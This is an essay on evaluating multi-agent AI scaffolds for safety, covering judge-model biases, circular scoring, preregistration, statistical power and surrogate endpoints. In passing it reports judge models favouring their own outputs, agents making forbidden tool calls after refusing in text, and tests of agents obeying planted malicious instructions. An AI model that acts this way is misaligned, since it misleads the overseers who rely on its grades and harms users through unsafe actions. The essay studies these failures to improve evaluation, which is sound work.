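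It may be impossible to fully hide which model produced an output. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the models only selected sentences from a shared list of 200 and wrote nothing themselves, yet a simple classifier still picked the right model out of ten 51% of the time. A recognisable source makes bias possible but not certain, however. When the selections had no labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own, once the researchers allowed for quality and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

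### What judge models favour

In the rankings by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, even after they adjusted for who wrote it. Longer answers may have deserved some of that rise, since completeness was one of the criteria. Their advantage is harder to justify in an earlier experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, where long answers kept their high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

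*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no link between length and verdict across 21 judges comparing chatbot answers; the correlation never exceeded 0.011. An average like this can hide opposite tendencies, such as favoring complete answers and disliking padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the two separately. When the extra words were only filler, three judges still preferred the longer answer, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all the judges usually preferred the complete one. An evaluator can check for a preference for filler by adding some to a few answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

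People also favour longer texts. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 participants compared two legal documents that the researchers had written to be of similar quality. The longer one seemed more correct to 34 of them and the shorter one to 9. Judge models may favour length even more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judge models with human raters and finds that, on most criteria, most of the models have a stronger preference for longer answers.

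Some judges also favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 58%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a percentage point of 50%. Qwen 3 8B gave highly consistent verdicts, so repeating the test in the same order would not reveal its bias. If the order is random, position bias doesn't favour either system, but it makes any real difference between them harder to detect.

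The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the verdict changes. But *Judging the Judges* reports that swapping the order lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on pairs designed to mislead.

For scaffolds that mix models, the most relevant bias is a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Ansari and colleagues found that, across all 620 medical questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For all answers from the judge's family, including its own, the gap was 1.27 places. These figures measure how much judges disagree. The doctors' ratings could show which judge was right, but they are not yet complete.

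In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked model judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with an objective standard, the actual test results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from other model families, but that ratio is based on few mistakes, because GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and several judges showed no clear bias. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after an adjustment for its general strictness.

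Some researchers doubt that this is favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The right test would then be to compare how often it approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally wrong answers from a similar model. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that uncertainty on hard questions explains almost 90% of measured self-preference. Either way, a model that couldn't answer a question correctly is a poor choice to check the answer.

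If a scaffold and its single-agent baseline both run on model M, a judge's bias toward M's outputs raises both scores and should largely cancel out, but not if a second model edits only the scaffold's answers. In Microsoft's Critique, where Claude reviews GPT's reports, a Claude judge might favour the reviewed reports and a GPT judge might favour the unreviewed ones. A judge from a third model family avoids this problem. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

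Blinding should hide only the source of an answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges with and without the documents an answer was supposed to rest on. On one benchmark, the best judge without the documents reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with them reached 0.775. A judge of the warfarin answers should therefore see the patient's medication list and the interaction database's entry on ibuprofen.

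### When the reviewer also keeps the score

An evaluation is circular when the model or rubric that shapes a pipeline's answers also scores them. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40% of drafts at random, and the writer submits new ones until one passes, up to five drafts in total. Only about 1% of questions (0.4⁵) end with a rejected draft. If the reviewer's decisions are the outcome measure, the rate of unacceptable answers falls from 40% to 1%, a 97% reduction, but the answers are no safer than before.

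Now suppose that half of all drafts are unsafe, and that a better reviewer rejects 70% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. It also rejects 40% of first drafts, and its count also falls to 1%, but the true share of unsafe answers drops from 50% to about 26%. The two reviewers' records are identical, so they can't show whether the loop roughly halved the share of unsafe answers or left it unchanged.

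In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in search systems. They used Umbrela, a language-model tool that grades how relevant a document is, to reorder the results of systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessors confirmed that the reordering helped. But when Umbrela was also used for scoring, twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 using human labels.

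In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), judge models selected the best of several agents' answers and then helped score the answers they had selected. When two independent judges did the scoring instead, one mixed team's win rate fell from 93% to about 72%, though the team still came out ahead.

Replacing the judge model is not enough if the rubric stays the same. Suppose the reviewer is told to make every answer recommend seeing a doctor, and the rubric awards a point for that. The score will go up whether or not the advice on ibuprofen is right. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes three ways knowledge of an evaluation can inflate scores without intent to cheat. Developers may tune a system to the measured criteria and neglect others, adapt its outputs to the grader's prompt and model, or predict the facts that the grader will look for. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends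 using a different judge or rubric for the final results.

### Two evaluators and an 89% reduction

In *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops*, Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that a review loop reduced ethical violations by 89% and downgraded the risk in 92% of cases. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers in that run. Med-PaLM wrote them in a second run, where the figures were slightly lower. Each model answered 900 adversarial medical prompts. Llama 3.1 scored every draft from 0 to 9 for violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and Phi-4 assigned a risk level from 1 to 5. The model that wrote the answer revised it until both numbers were 2 or lower, or until it reached the limit of five rounds.

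The same two evaluators also scored the outcome. The 89% is the fall in their violation score between the first draft and the last, and the paper describes no other scorer. A "risk downgrade" means a move from level 3 or higher to level 2 or lower, the level at which the loop stops. For DeepSeek R1, 70% of first drafts were at level 3 or higher, compared with 5% of final answers, which alone implies a downgrade rate of about 93%. The reported 92% is therefore nearly the same finding as the loop meeting its own stopping rule on 94% of prompts.

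Ghafoor and colleagues compared the revised answers only with each writer model's first draft. They did not test a model that revised its answer without the evaluators, or one that used the same compute in another way. No clinician rated the answers. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators' judgements are not ground truth and call for checks against clinicians' ratings.

A writer can also get a lower, better score on the risk scale by deleting advice. Level 1 is for answers with no actionable medical guidance, level 3 for recommendations that need a clinician's input, and level 5 for answers that address a life-threatening emergency. Many adversarial prompts deserve a refusal, but the results do not distinguish justified refusals from cases where the loop removed useful advice.

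Some of the counts are inconsistent as well. Of the 900 prompts given to DeepSeek R1, 52 never met the thresholds and so must have used all five rounds, yet the paper lists only 18 prompts at five rounds. The listed counts give an average of 2.10 rounds, but the paper reports 2.34.

The figures support only the claim that, within a few rounds, both writers could usually produce text that these two evaluators accepted. They do not show that the answers became safer for patients. To test that, clinicians would have to rate first drafts, final answers and compute-matched answers from a single model, in random order and without knowing which was which.

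### Checking a judge against experts

An evaluator who can't afford experts for every answer can have them score a sample and see whether a judge model agrees. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this. If experts and judge each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

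Here, 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure excludes and their kappa seems to include.

For the diabetes answers, Guo and colleagues report how well the experts agreed with one another as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores for the same answer are no more alike than their scores for different answers. For a single rater it was 0.27 for overall quality and only 0.09 for clinical accuracy. A judge that failed to match one specialist's accuracy scores would do no worse than the other specialists. Averaging three raters raised the figure for overall quality to 0.53, so the average is a better target for a judge.

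Even this agreement came largely from the raters preferring the system's answers to the specialists'. Within each group, they hardly agreed on which answers were good, with a single-rater figure of 0.15 for the system's answers and 0.05 for the specialists'.

A judge therefore needs separate validation for each arm of the comparison. Suppose both systems make serious errors in 20% of answers. The judge never raises a false alarm, but it misses 10% of the single model's errors and 40% of the scaffold's, perhaps because a reviewer has made them sound more careful. It will report error rates of 18% for the single model and 12% for the scaffold, so the scaffold seems to have removed a third of the errors. Yet across both arms the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83, so pooled validation would not reveal the problem.

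Developers often improve a judge by adjusting its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which developers compare a judge's scores with expert scores, examine the mismatches, change the prompt and repeat. The evaluator should report the final agreement on answers that were not used in this tuning. The automated grader of NOHARM, a benchmark of harm in medical advice, needs the same checks.

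### From 91.1% to 75.0%

An agreement figure also depends on whose labels the judge agrees with. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, an October study of small models that screen requests for AI agents, Li (2026) audited the study's first version. In one experiment, a larger language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acted as a safety reviewer and decided which requests an agent should refuse. The first version reported that this reviewer agreed with the public datasets' labels 91.1% of the time. When Li recalculated every number from the raw outputs, the figure fell to 75.0%.

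The cause was a software bug that returned the wrong comparison. The reviewer agreed 91.1% of the time with labels that another language model, GLM-4.6, had produced by applying a written policy. GLM-4.6 agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 72.8% of requests. The two models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the original labels, so a high score against another model's labels is weak evidence of agreement with people.

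The datasets and the policy define harm differently, and some of the labels may be mistaken, so the corrected figure does not mean that the reviewer was wrong a quarter of the time. Recalculating from the raw outputs caught the bug, which blinding the analyst would not have done. Li has published those outputs so that others can repeat the calculation. Favourable results should be checked this way as well as disappointing ones, because people rarely look for errors in a number they like.

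### Outcomes that need no judge

Exact-match and executable tests largely remove the need to blind the scorer. A program that compares a calculated dose with the correct one returns the same result whoever wrote the answer, and headings or hedges can't influence it.

Several safety outcomes have tests of this kind. A program can check whether a structured prescription contains a forbidden drug combination, whether generated code resists a known attack, or whether an agent has disclosed a fake phone number that the evaluator planted in its files. It can also check whether an agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Li built a related test for detectors of such instructions, using 120 ordinary passages, each in a clean version and a version containing a planted attack, so the right answer was known in advance.

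These tests can still be circular. If a scaffold revises its code until it passes a test suite, the evaluator can't use the same suite to measure the outcome and needs tests that neither system has had access to. Someone also has to choose the labels and decide how to count runs that crash, so the analyst should stay blinded. No simple program can decide whether a missing warning matters in the prose advice given to the woman with the sore knee.

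## What must be fixed before the results are seen?

Before seeing results, an evaluator should fix the main outcome, the baseline, the resource to be matched across systems, the tuning each system gets, the rules for handling unusable runs, the number of questions and the statistical test. There are several reasonable choices for each of these. Someone who chooses after seeing the scores will tend to keep the version that shows a gain, perhaps without noticing.

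### How a scaffold with no effect can show a gain

Suppose adding a reviewer has no effect on a medication assistant's performance. Its developers could test it on four benchmarks with three models, allow one, two or three rounds of review, try two prompts and score the answers in two ways. That makes 144 versions of the test. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain by luck, three or four will do so on average. A paper that reported only those could describe them as consistent gains across models and benchmarks.

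The stopping point must also be fixed in advance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were really equal, and researchers often call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the systems are equal, a team that calculates the p-value once, after all 500 questions, has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a significant difference. That chance rises to about 14% if the team calculates it after every hundred questions and stops at the first value below 0.05.

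Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models. But a researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

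Vaccaro's list of such choices also includes the number of agents, their roles, who talks to whom, how much compute each condition gets and when to retry a failed call. All of these come up in tests of scaffolds. In the headache study by Wu and colleagues, the choice of prompt alone determined whether the scaffold helped or hurt four of the five models.

### Twenty designs with no real advantage

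Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a developer who tries several scaffold designs on 100 development questions and keeps the best. In all 500 simulated evaluations, every design was exactly as accurate as the baseline, so any measured gain was false. The table shows how often the winning design seemed to beat the baseline, first when the developer did not account for having picked the best of several designs, and then when the developer tested the winner on 250 new questions.

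| Designs tried | False gains, search ignored | False gains, new questions | Average overstatement of the winner's lead | Total compute, as a multiple of the final test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.3 points | 1.40 |
| 5 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 3.9 points | 2.33 |
| 20 | 24.6% | 2.0% | 6.9 points | 5.83 |

Twenty independent tries, each with a 2.4% chance of a false gain, would produce at least one false gain 38% of the time. The simulated rate is lower because all the designs answered the same questions and faced the same baseline, so their chance errors were correlated. Testing on new questions kept the rate near its normal level, however many designs the developer had tried.

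The overstatement is also large compared with the effects under study. With twenty designs, luck adds 6.9 points to the winner's lead, while the best mixture-of-agents in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests beat voting by 2.7 points.

Reporting the best of several scores can also inflate the baseline, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did for their single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the best of six equally good runs will be about 1.27 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is two points, that adds about 2.5 points.

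### What the plan should contain

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Clinical researchers have done this for decades, and psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro wants the same for behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Neither deals with scaffold comparisons, but both try to restrict choices much like those researchers make when comparing scaffolds.

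Here is a possible plan for testing the claim that a writer and a reviewer, both running on model M, make fewer serious errors than model M alone.

| Decision | Example entry | What the entry prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint | Share of answers with a potentially serious error, according to two blinded pharmacists, with a third to settle disagreements | Measuring twelve qualities and reporting the one that improved |
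| Comparator | Model M reviewing and revising its own draft | Switching to a weaker baseline |
| Matched resource | Total tokens per question, with at least as many for the single model | Switching to money or delay if tokens give the wrong answer |
| Tuning effort | Twenty prompts for each system, tried on the same 100 development questions | Polishing one system and neglecting the other |
| Exclusions | Duplicate enquiries only, removed before either system runs | Dropping questions that the scaffold got wrong |
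| Failed calls | One retry for either system, after which the answer counts as an error | Leaving out runs that crashed |
| Analysis | One paired test on all 500 questions, after the last answer has a score | Stopping early, or trying several tests |

Some entries in the plan need more detail than researchers usually give. Vaccaro asks for the exact prompts and model version, because a provider can change the model behind a familiar name. If a judge model scores the answers, its version and prompt belong in the plan too. Trying several prompts in pilot work is acceptable, but Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose that work, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

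A plan can allow for changes if it includes the rule for making them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%. They write that rule down before the pilot, so the choice of questions can't depend on which system is ahead.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that researchers report how many cases they excluded and the reason for each, and repeat the analysis with those cases included. If they must change a metric during the study, they should report the results under both versions. They should also decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter in practice. For reporting trials, the guidelines rely on CONSORT, a widely used checklist, and its extension CONSORT-AI, which covers matters such as the version of the algorithm.

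The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims. This makes sense in a field with so many choices and so few replications. But it takes about 70% more cases to have the same chance of detecting a real effect, and some teams will not be able to run that many.

### A pilot on value-added tax

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* shows a plan in use. Each of its 40 synthetic cases describes a sale, often across a border, and requires five decisions, from classifying the goods to working out whether the seller or the buyer owes the tax. A rule-based program supplies the correct answers, so the study needs no judge. In one arm, a single agent makes all five decisions. In the others, a program that doesn't use a language model assigns the decisions to one, two, three or five workers.

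Before looking at the main results, the researcher chose four headline comparisons, the most important being the token-matched one between the two-worker team and the single agent. The researcher also decided that a run which never passed the format checks would count as wrong, and wrote down in advance that if the token-matched difference was not significant and its 95% interval included zero, the conclusion would have to be that a larger prompt budget could explain the team's advantage.

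Every system handled every case five times.

| System | Right | Tokens per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 11,899 |
| Single agent, matched to two workers | 76.5% | 13,230 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 |

The two-worker team was 6.5 points more accurate than the matched single agent, but the interval ran from 2.5 points worse to 16.5 points better. The paper therefore draws the conclusion its plan required, and adds that the result is inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. That seems right. The single agent gained only one point from 11% more tokens, which suggests that something other than tokens limited its accuracy. It also used 9.3% fewer tokens than the team, which was within the planned margin of 10%, but under the PACE rule even a clear win for the team would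 have left some doubt.

The plan mattered most for a comparison that looked like a success. The two-worker team beat the one-worker team by 11 points, with a p-value of 0.043. Because there were four headline tests, the researcher applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four. This raised the value to 0.172, which is not significant. Without the plan, someone could have chosen this comparison as the headline after seeing the results and reported that dividing the work significantly improves accuracy.

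The plan also included a comparison with whichever team did best. The researcher labelled it "post-selection" and kept it out of the headline tests, because the top team has usually had some luck. Teams with two and three workers tied, and the paper discloses that the tie-breaking rule, lower token use, was chosen only after the tie. The comparison added little, because tuning the single agent for the second budget led to the same prompt as before, so the run repeated the earlier one and got 76.0%.

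The study also shows the limits of a plan. The study's software had three faults. One withheld an amount from the worker that needed it, and another left the matched single agents running on an untuned prompt. The researcher repaired the faults, reran the affected tests and archived the old outputs. An outsider has to take some of this on trust, because the plan was in the researcher's own version-control repository, not a public registry. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi handled the plan for the PACE experiment in a similar way and published its hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone edits the text. A hash can prove the date of a plan only if someone else had a copy of the hash before the results came in.

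### How many cases would have settled it?

The chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size is its power, and 80% is a common target. For a paired comparison of averages, the number of cases needed is about

n = (2.8 / d)²

where d is the average difference between the systems divided by the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* recommends about 90 cases for a full study, which suits effects with d near 0.3. But d was only 0.20 in the matched-token comparison, and the formula then gives 196 cases. A follow-up with 90 would probably leave the main question open again.

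Running 40 cases five times each gives less information than running 200 different cases, because a case that is hard on the first run tends to be hard on the fifth. The single agent's 95% interval ran from 66.5% to 84.0%. Treating its 200 runs as independent would have given roughly 69.5% to 81.5%, which is too narrow.

### Pairing by question

When every answer is either right or wrong, McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired data. It sets aside questions that both systems got right or both got wrong, then checks whether the remaining questions favor one system more often than chance would explain.

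Testing both systems on the same questions makes a difference in error rates easier to detect when the systems tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose a single model makes serious errors on 50 of 500 questions and a scaffold on 35. If they answered different questions, the p-value would be about 0.09. If they answered the same 500 and both failed on 25 of them, then only the single model failed on another 25 and only the scaffold on another 10, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.017. If both failed on only five, the split would be 45 to 30 and the p-value about 0.11.

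Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential scaffold got right. By the same test, two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) calculates how many tasks an evaluator needs for 80% power when the weaker system succeeds half the time. The figures for paired comparisons assume that the two systems' results differ on 32% of tasks, as they did for two of the systems in the paper.

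| Gain to detect | Different tasks for each system | Same tasks for both |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 1,565 per system | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 per system | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 per system | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 per system | 61 |

The benchmark they used, τ²-bench retail, has 114 public customer-service tasks. One paired run on all of them can reliably detect a 15-point gain but not a 10-point gain.

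### The same system, run twice

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set out to test whether agents do better when they can read notes about earlier failed attempts. They compared a system without notes to two that delivered notes in different ways. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and tried each of 100 tasks twice. There were no notes on the first try, so all three should have performed about equally.

One of the two systems with notes succeeded on 27 tasks that the other failed, and failed on 9 that the other completed. This 18-point gap had a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran everything again, the gap was 3 points in the other direction. They also compared the system without notes to the one whose code had no effect while the notes were empty. That gap was 10 points in the first run and zero in the second.

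The differences arose even though the researchers had set the model to choose its most probable token at every step. The provider offers no way to make replies exactly repeatable. Another copy of the model played the customer, and a change in how it phrased a request could change the rest of the conversation.

Chance produces gaps of this size more often than one might expect. If two equal systems disagree on 32 tasks out of 100 and chance decides each disagreement, the standard deviation of the gap is √32, or about 5.7 points, so a 10-point gap will appear fairly often. McNemar's test already accounts for this noise, so the 18-point gap was a rare false positive, and a second run was an easy way to expose it.

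Kaliyev and Maryanskyy note that seven of ten published gains from coordination are smaller than 12 points, the upper end of their combined interval for the two equivalent systems. They present this as a reason to measure noise, not as a verdict on those papers. That caution is needed because noise depends on the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the standard deviation would be only 1.8 points, and a gain of 6 points could be well established. Noise also varied with the setting, and on 30 airline tasks the same systems showed almost no gap on the first try. An evaluator should therefore run one system twice on the actual benchmark instead of relying on a noise estimate from another study.

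A disturbance that affects a whole run, such as a model update between one system's run and the other's, can distort the comparison, and adding more tasks will not correct it. Alternating between the systems question by question avoids this problem.

The study did not settle the original question about the notes. On the second try, all three systems completed 54% of tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked only at tasks that both systems in a comparison had failed the first time, where notes could have helped. The two systems' second-try results differed on between 8 and 17 of these tasks per comparison. With eight differences, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all eight favor the same system. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call this no detectable effect rather than proof that the notes are useless. They disclose that they applied this narrower measure to data they had already collected.

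### Rare harms

Severe harm is rarer than error in general, so a test of safety needs more cases. Suppose a single model gives severely harmful advice in 4% of answers (p₁) and a scaffold in 2% (p₂), and let p̄ be their average, 3%. If each system answers different questions, the number of answers needed from each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 to 80% power. The result is about 1,140 answers per system, or about 1,940 at the stricter threshold of 0.005. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes about 360. A test with 500 questions is therefore large enough to show that a scaffold halves a 12% rate of serious errors, but far too small to show that it halves the rate of severe harm.

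Testing both systems on the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the scaffold removes half of the harmful answers and never adds one, about 390 questions are enough. If it removes harm from 3% of answers and introduces it into 1%, about 780 are needed. If the two systems fail on unrelated questions, the number is back to about 1,140. An evaluator can make overlapping failures more likely by giving the same first draft to a separate reviewer and to the single model for self-review.

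Small safety tests can easily give the wrong result. If the single model gives harmful answers about 4% of the time and the scaffold about 2%, then in a test with 100 different questions for each system, the scaffold will still produce at least as many harmful answers as the single model about a quarter of the time.

A test that finds no harm at all is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

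p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 3%, or one patient in 34, after 100 cases without harm. Supporting a claim of less than one harm in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without harm. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the formula to the PACE audit, where a check of 40 extracted records found no mistakes, and obtained an upper limit of 7.2% on the error rate. The rule requires independent cases, so 20 questions asked five times each do not count as 100 cases.

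### Does a plan slow the work down?

AI models change every few months, so a team that waits for a registered study may get a careful answer about an obsolete system. Some researchers also think that cheap experiments make registration unnecessary, because anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it.

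Vaccaro replies that the low cost of testing AI agents makes a plan more necessary. Recruiting people is expensive, which discourages psychologists from trying hundreds of versions of a study, but almost nothing discourages someone who tests AI agents. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because others can repeat the final version but can't see the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

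A plan also leaves room for exploration. Researchers can try anything, label the results as exploratory and then test the interesting ones on cases they have held back. The VAT pilot produced a result worth testing this way. To see how the systems handled failures, the researcher made a worker time out once on each case. The one-worker team's accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, the highest score in the study, while its token use nearly tripled. The restart apparently gave the team several attempts, and the format checks filtered out some bad ones. The plan contained no prediction about this, and the paper presents it as a descriptive finding. A follow-up could test on new cases whether repeated attempts with such checks beat a team of workers that uses the same number of tokens.

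Planning has drawbacks. Researchers sometimes have to report an analysis they no longer think is the best one, although they can add a better one and explain the change. Held-back cases also become development data once developers have seen the results on them, so a company that releases a new version every month would need new cases every month. It could keep the same plan and change only the model version and the questions. Collecting and scoring the answers will usually take longer than writing the plan, and a sound test requires that work anyway.

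Cheating is harder to deal with, because someone can run the whole experiment, find a version that works and only then register it. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare that they have not begun collecting data, which makes lying riskier but does not prevent it. A better safeguard for a medication assistant is to test it on questions that do not exist yet. If the hospital files its plan on the last day of March and tests on the enquiries patients send in April, nobody can have tuned either system to them.

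## What should count as a safer output?

A scaffold's outputs should count as safer if they lead to less of a harm the evaluator named in advance and the scaffold stays nearly as useful as the single-agent baseline. Usefulness belongs in the definition because a system can avoid almost every harmful statement by refusing to answer. The evaluator has to name the harm because "safer" has at least four meanings, and a scaffold can be safer in one sense but not in another.

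### Four meanings of "safer"

For a medication assistant, a claim of greater safety could mean any of these:

- Fewer harmful answers to ordinary requests. The assistant less often tells the woman on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen.
- Fewer answers to harmful requests. It more often refuses somebody who asks how to poison a relative with warfarin.
- Fewer harmful actions by an agent. With access to a pharmacy's ordering system, it less often orders ibuprofen for her.
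- Fewer people harmed. Fewer patients on warfarin end up in hospital with bleeding.

A system has to recognise bad intent, often from the request alone, to refuse the poisoner, but it has to know about drug interactions to advise the woman well. A filter for harmful requests will let her question through because nothing in it is suspicious, so even a perfect filter could leave the rate of bad advice unchanged.

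A written refusal does not guarantee harmless actions either, so an evaluator who reads only the text can record a harmful reply as safe. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools that could, for example, transfer money or open a patient's record. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden call when it had tools. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same mismatch within single replies, where 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a written refusal.

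### Scores that stand in for harm

Most evaluators can't observe patients, so they score text. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* defines a surrogate endpoint as something researchers measure in place of the result that matters to patients, such as feeling better or living longer. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke because trials of many drugs showed that lowering it prevents strokes. The agency calls a surrogate "reasonably likely" when the rationale is strong but the clinical data are insufficient, and a "candidate" while researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts benefit.

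A plausible surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. A randomised trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of those taking either drug had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo.

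For AI advice, a trial in Kenya comes closest to testing the link between better-looking work and better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that read their notes and commented on the diagnosis and treatment. The trial did not test a multi-agent scaffold, but the model reviewed the clinicians' work as a reviewer model in a scaffold would. Experts who examined 2,000 of the visits rated the assisted clinicians' work higher, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high.

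The effect on patients' health was much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Better treatment plans may therefore have improved health slightly or not at all.

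This may be partly because advice works only if somebody follows it. An expert panel rated 92% of a sample of the model's most serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. Similarly, a better answer about ibuprofen won't prevent bleeding if the woman has already taken the tablets.

By the FDA's standards, a pharmacist's count of serious errors is at best a reasonably likely surrogate for harm to patients. A count of refusals is even further removed from harm. A company that has measured only errors can claim to have reduced errors, but not injuries. The reporting checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* warns that trials that rely on surrogates may provide too little information on harms, so the company should also look for harms that its score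 leaves out.

### Omissions, weights and composite scores

Recommending ibuprofen to the woman on warfarin would be a harm of commission, which comes from recommending or doing something wrong. Failing to tell her that black stools can be a sign of bleeding and need urgent care would be a harm of omission. Omissions are easier to overlook because the scorer has to know what should have been there. They made up most of the harmful errors in NOHARM, the benchmark of harm in medical advice. A reviewer that deletes doubtful sentences may reduce harms of commission and increase harms of omission. Refusing to answer is also an omission if the person needed the advice.

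Here are invented results for a single model and for a scaffold whose reviewer blocks anything doubtful. Each system received 100 harmful requests and 500 enquiries from patients.

| Outcome | Single model | Scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests answered, of 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Patient enquiries refused, of 500 | 5 | 50 |
| Dangerous advice to patients, of 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Urgent advice missing, of 500 | 15 | 35 |

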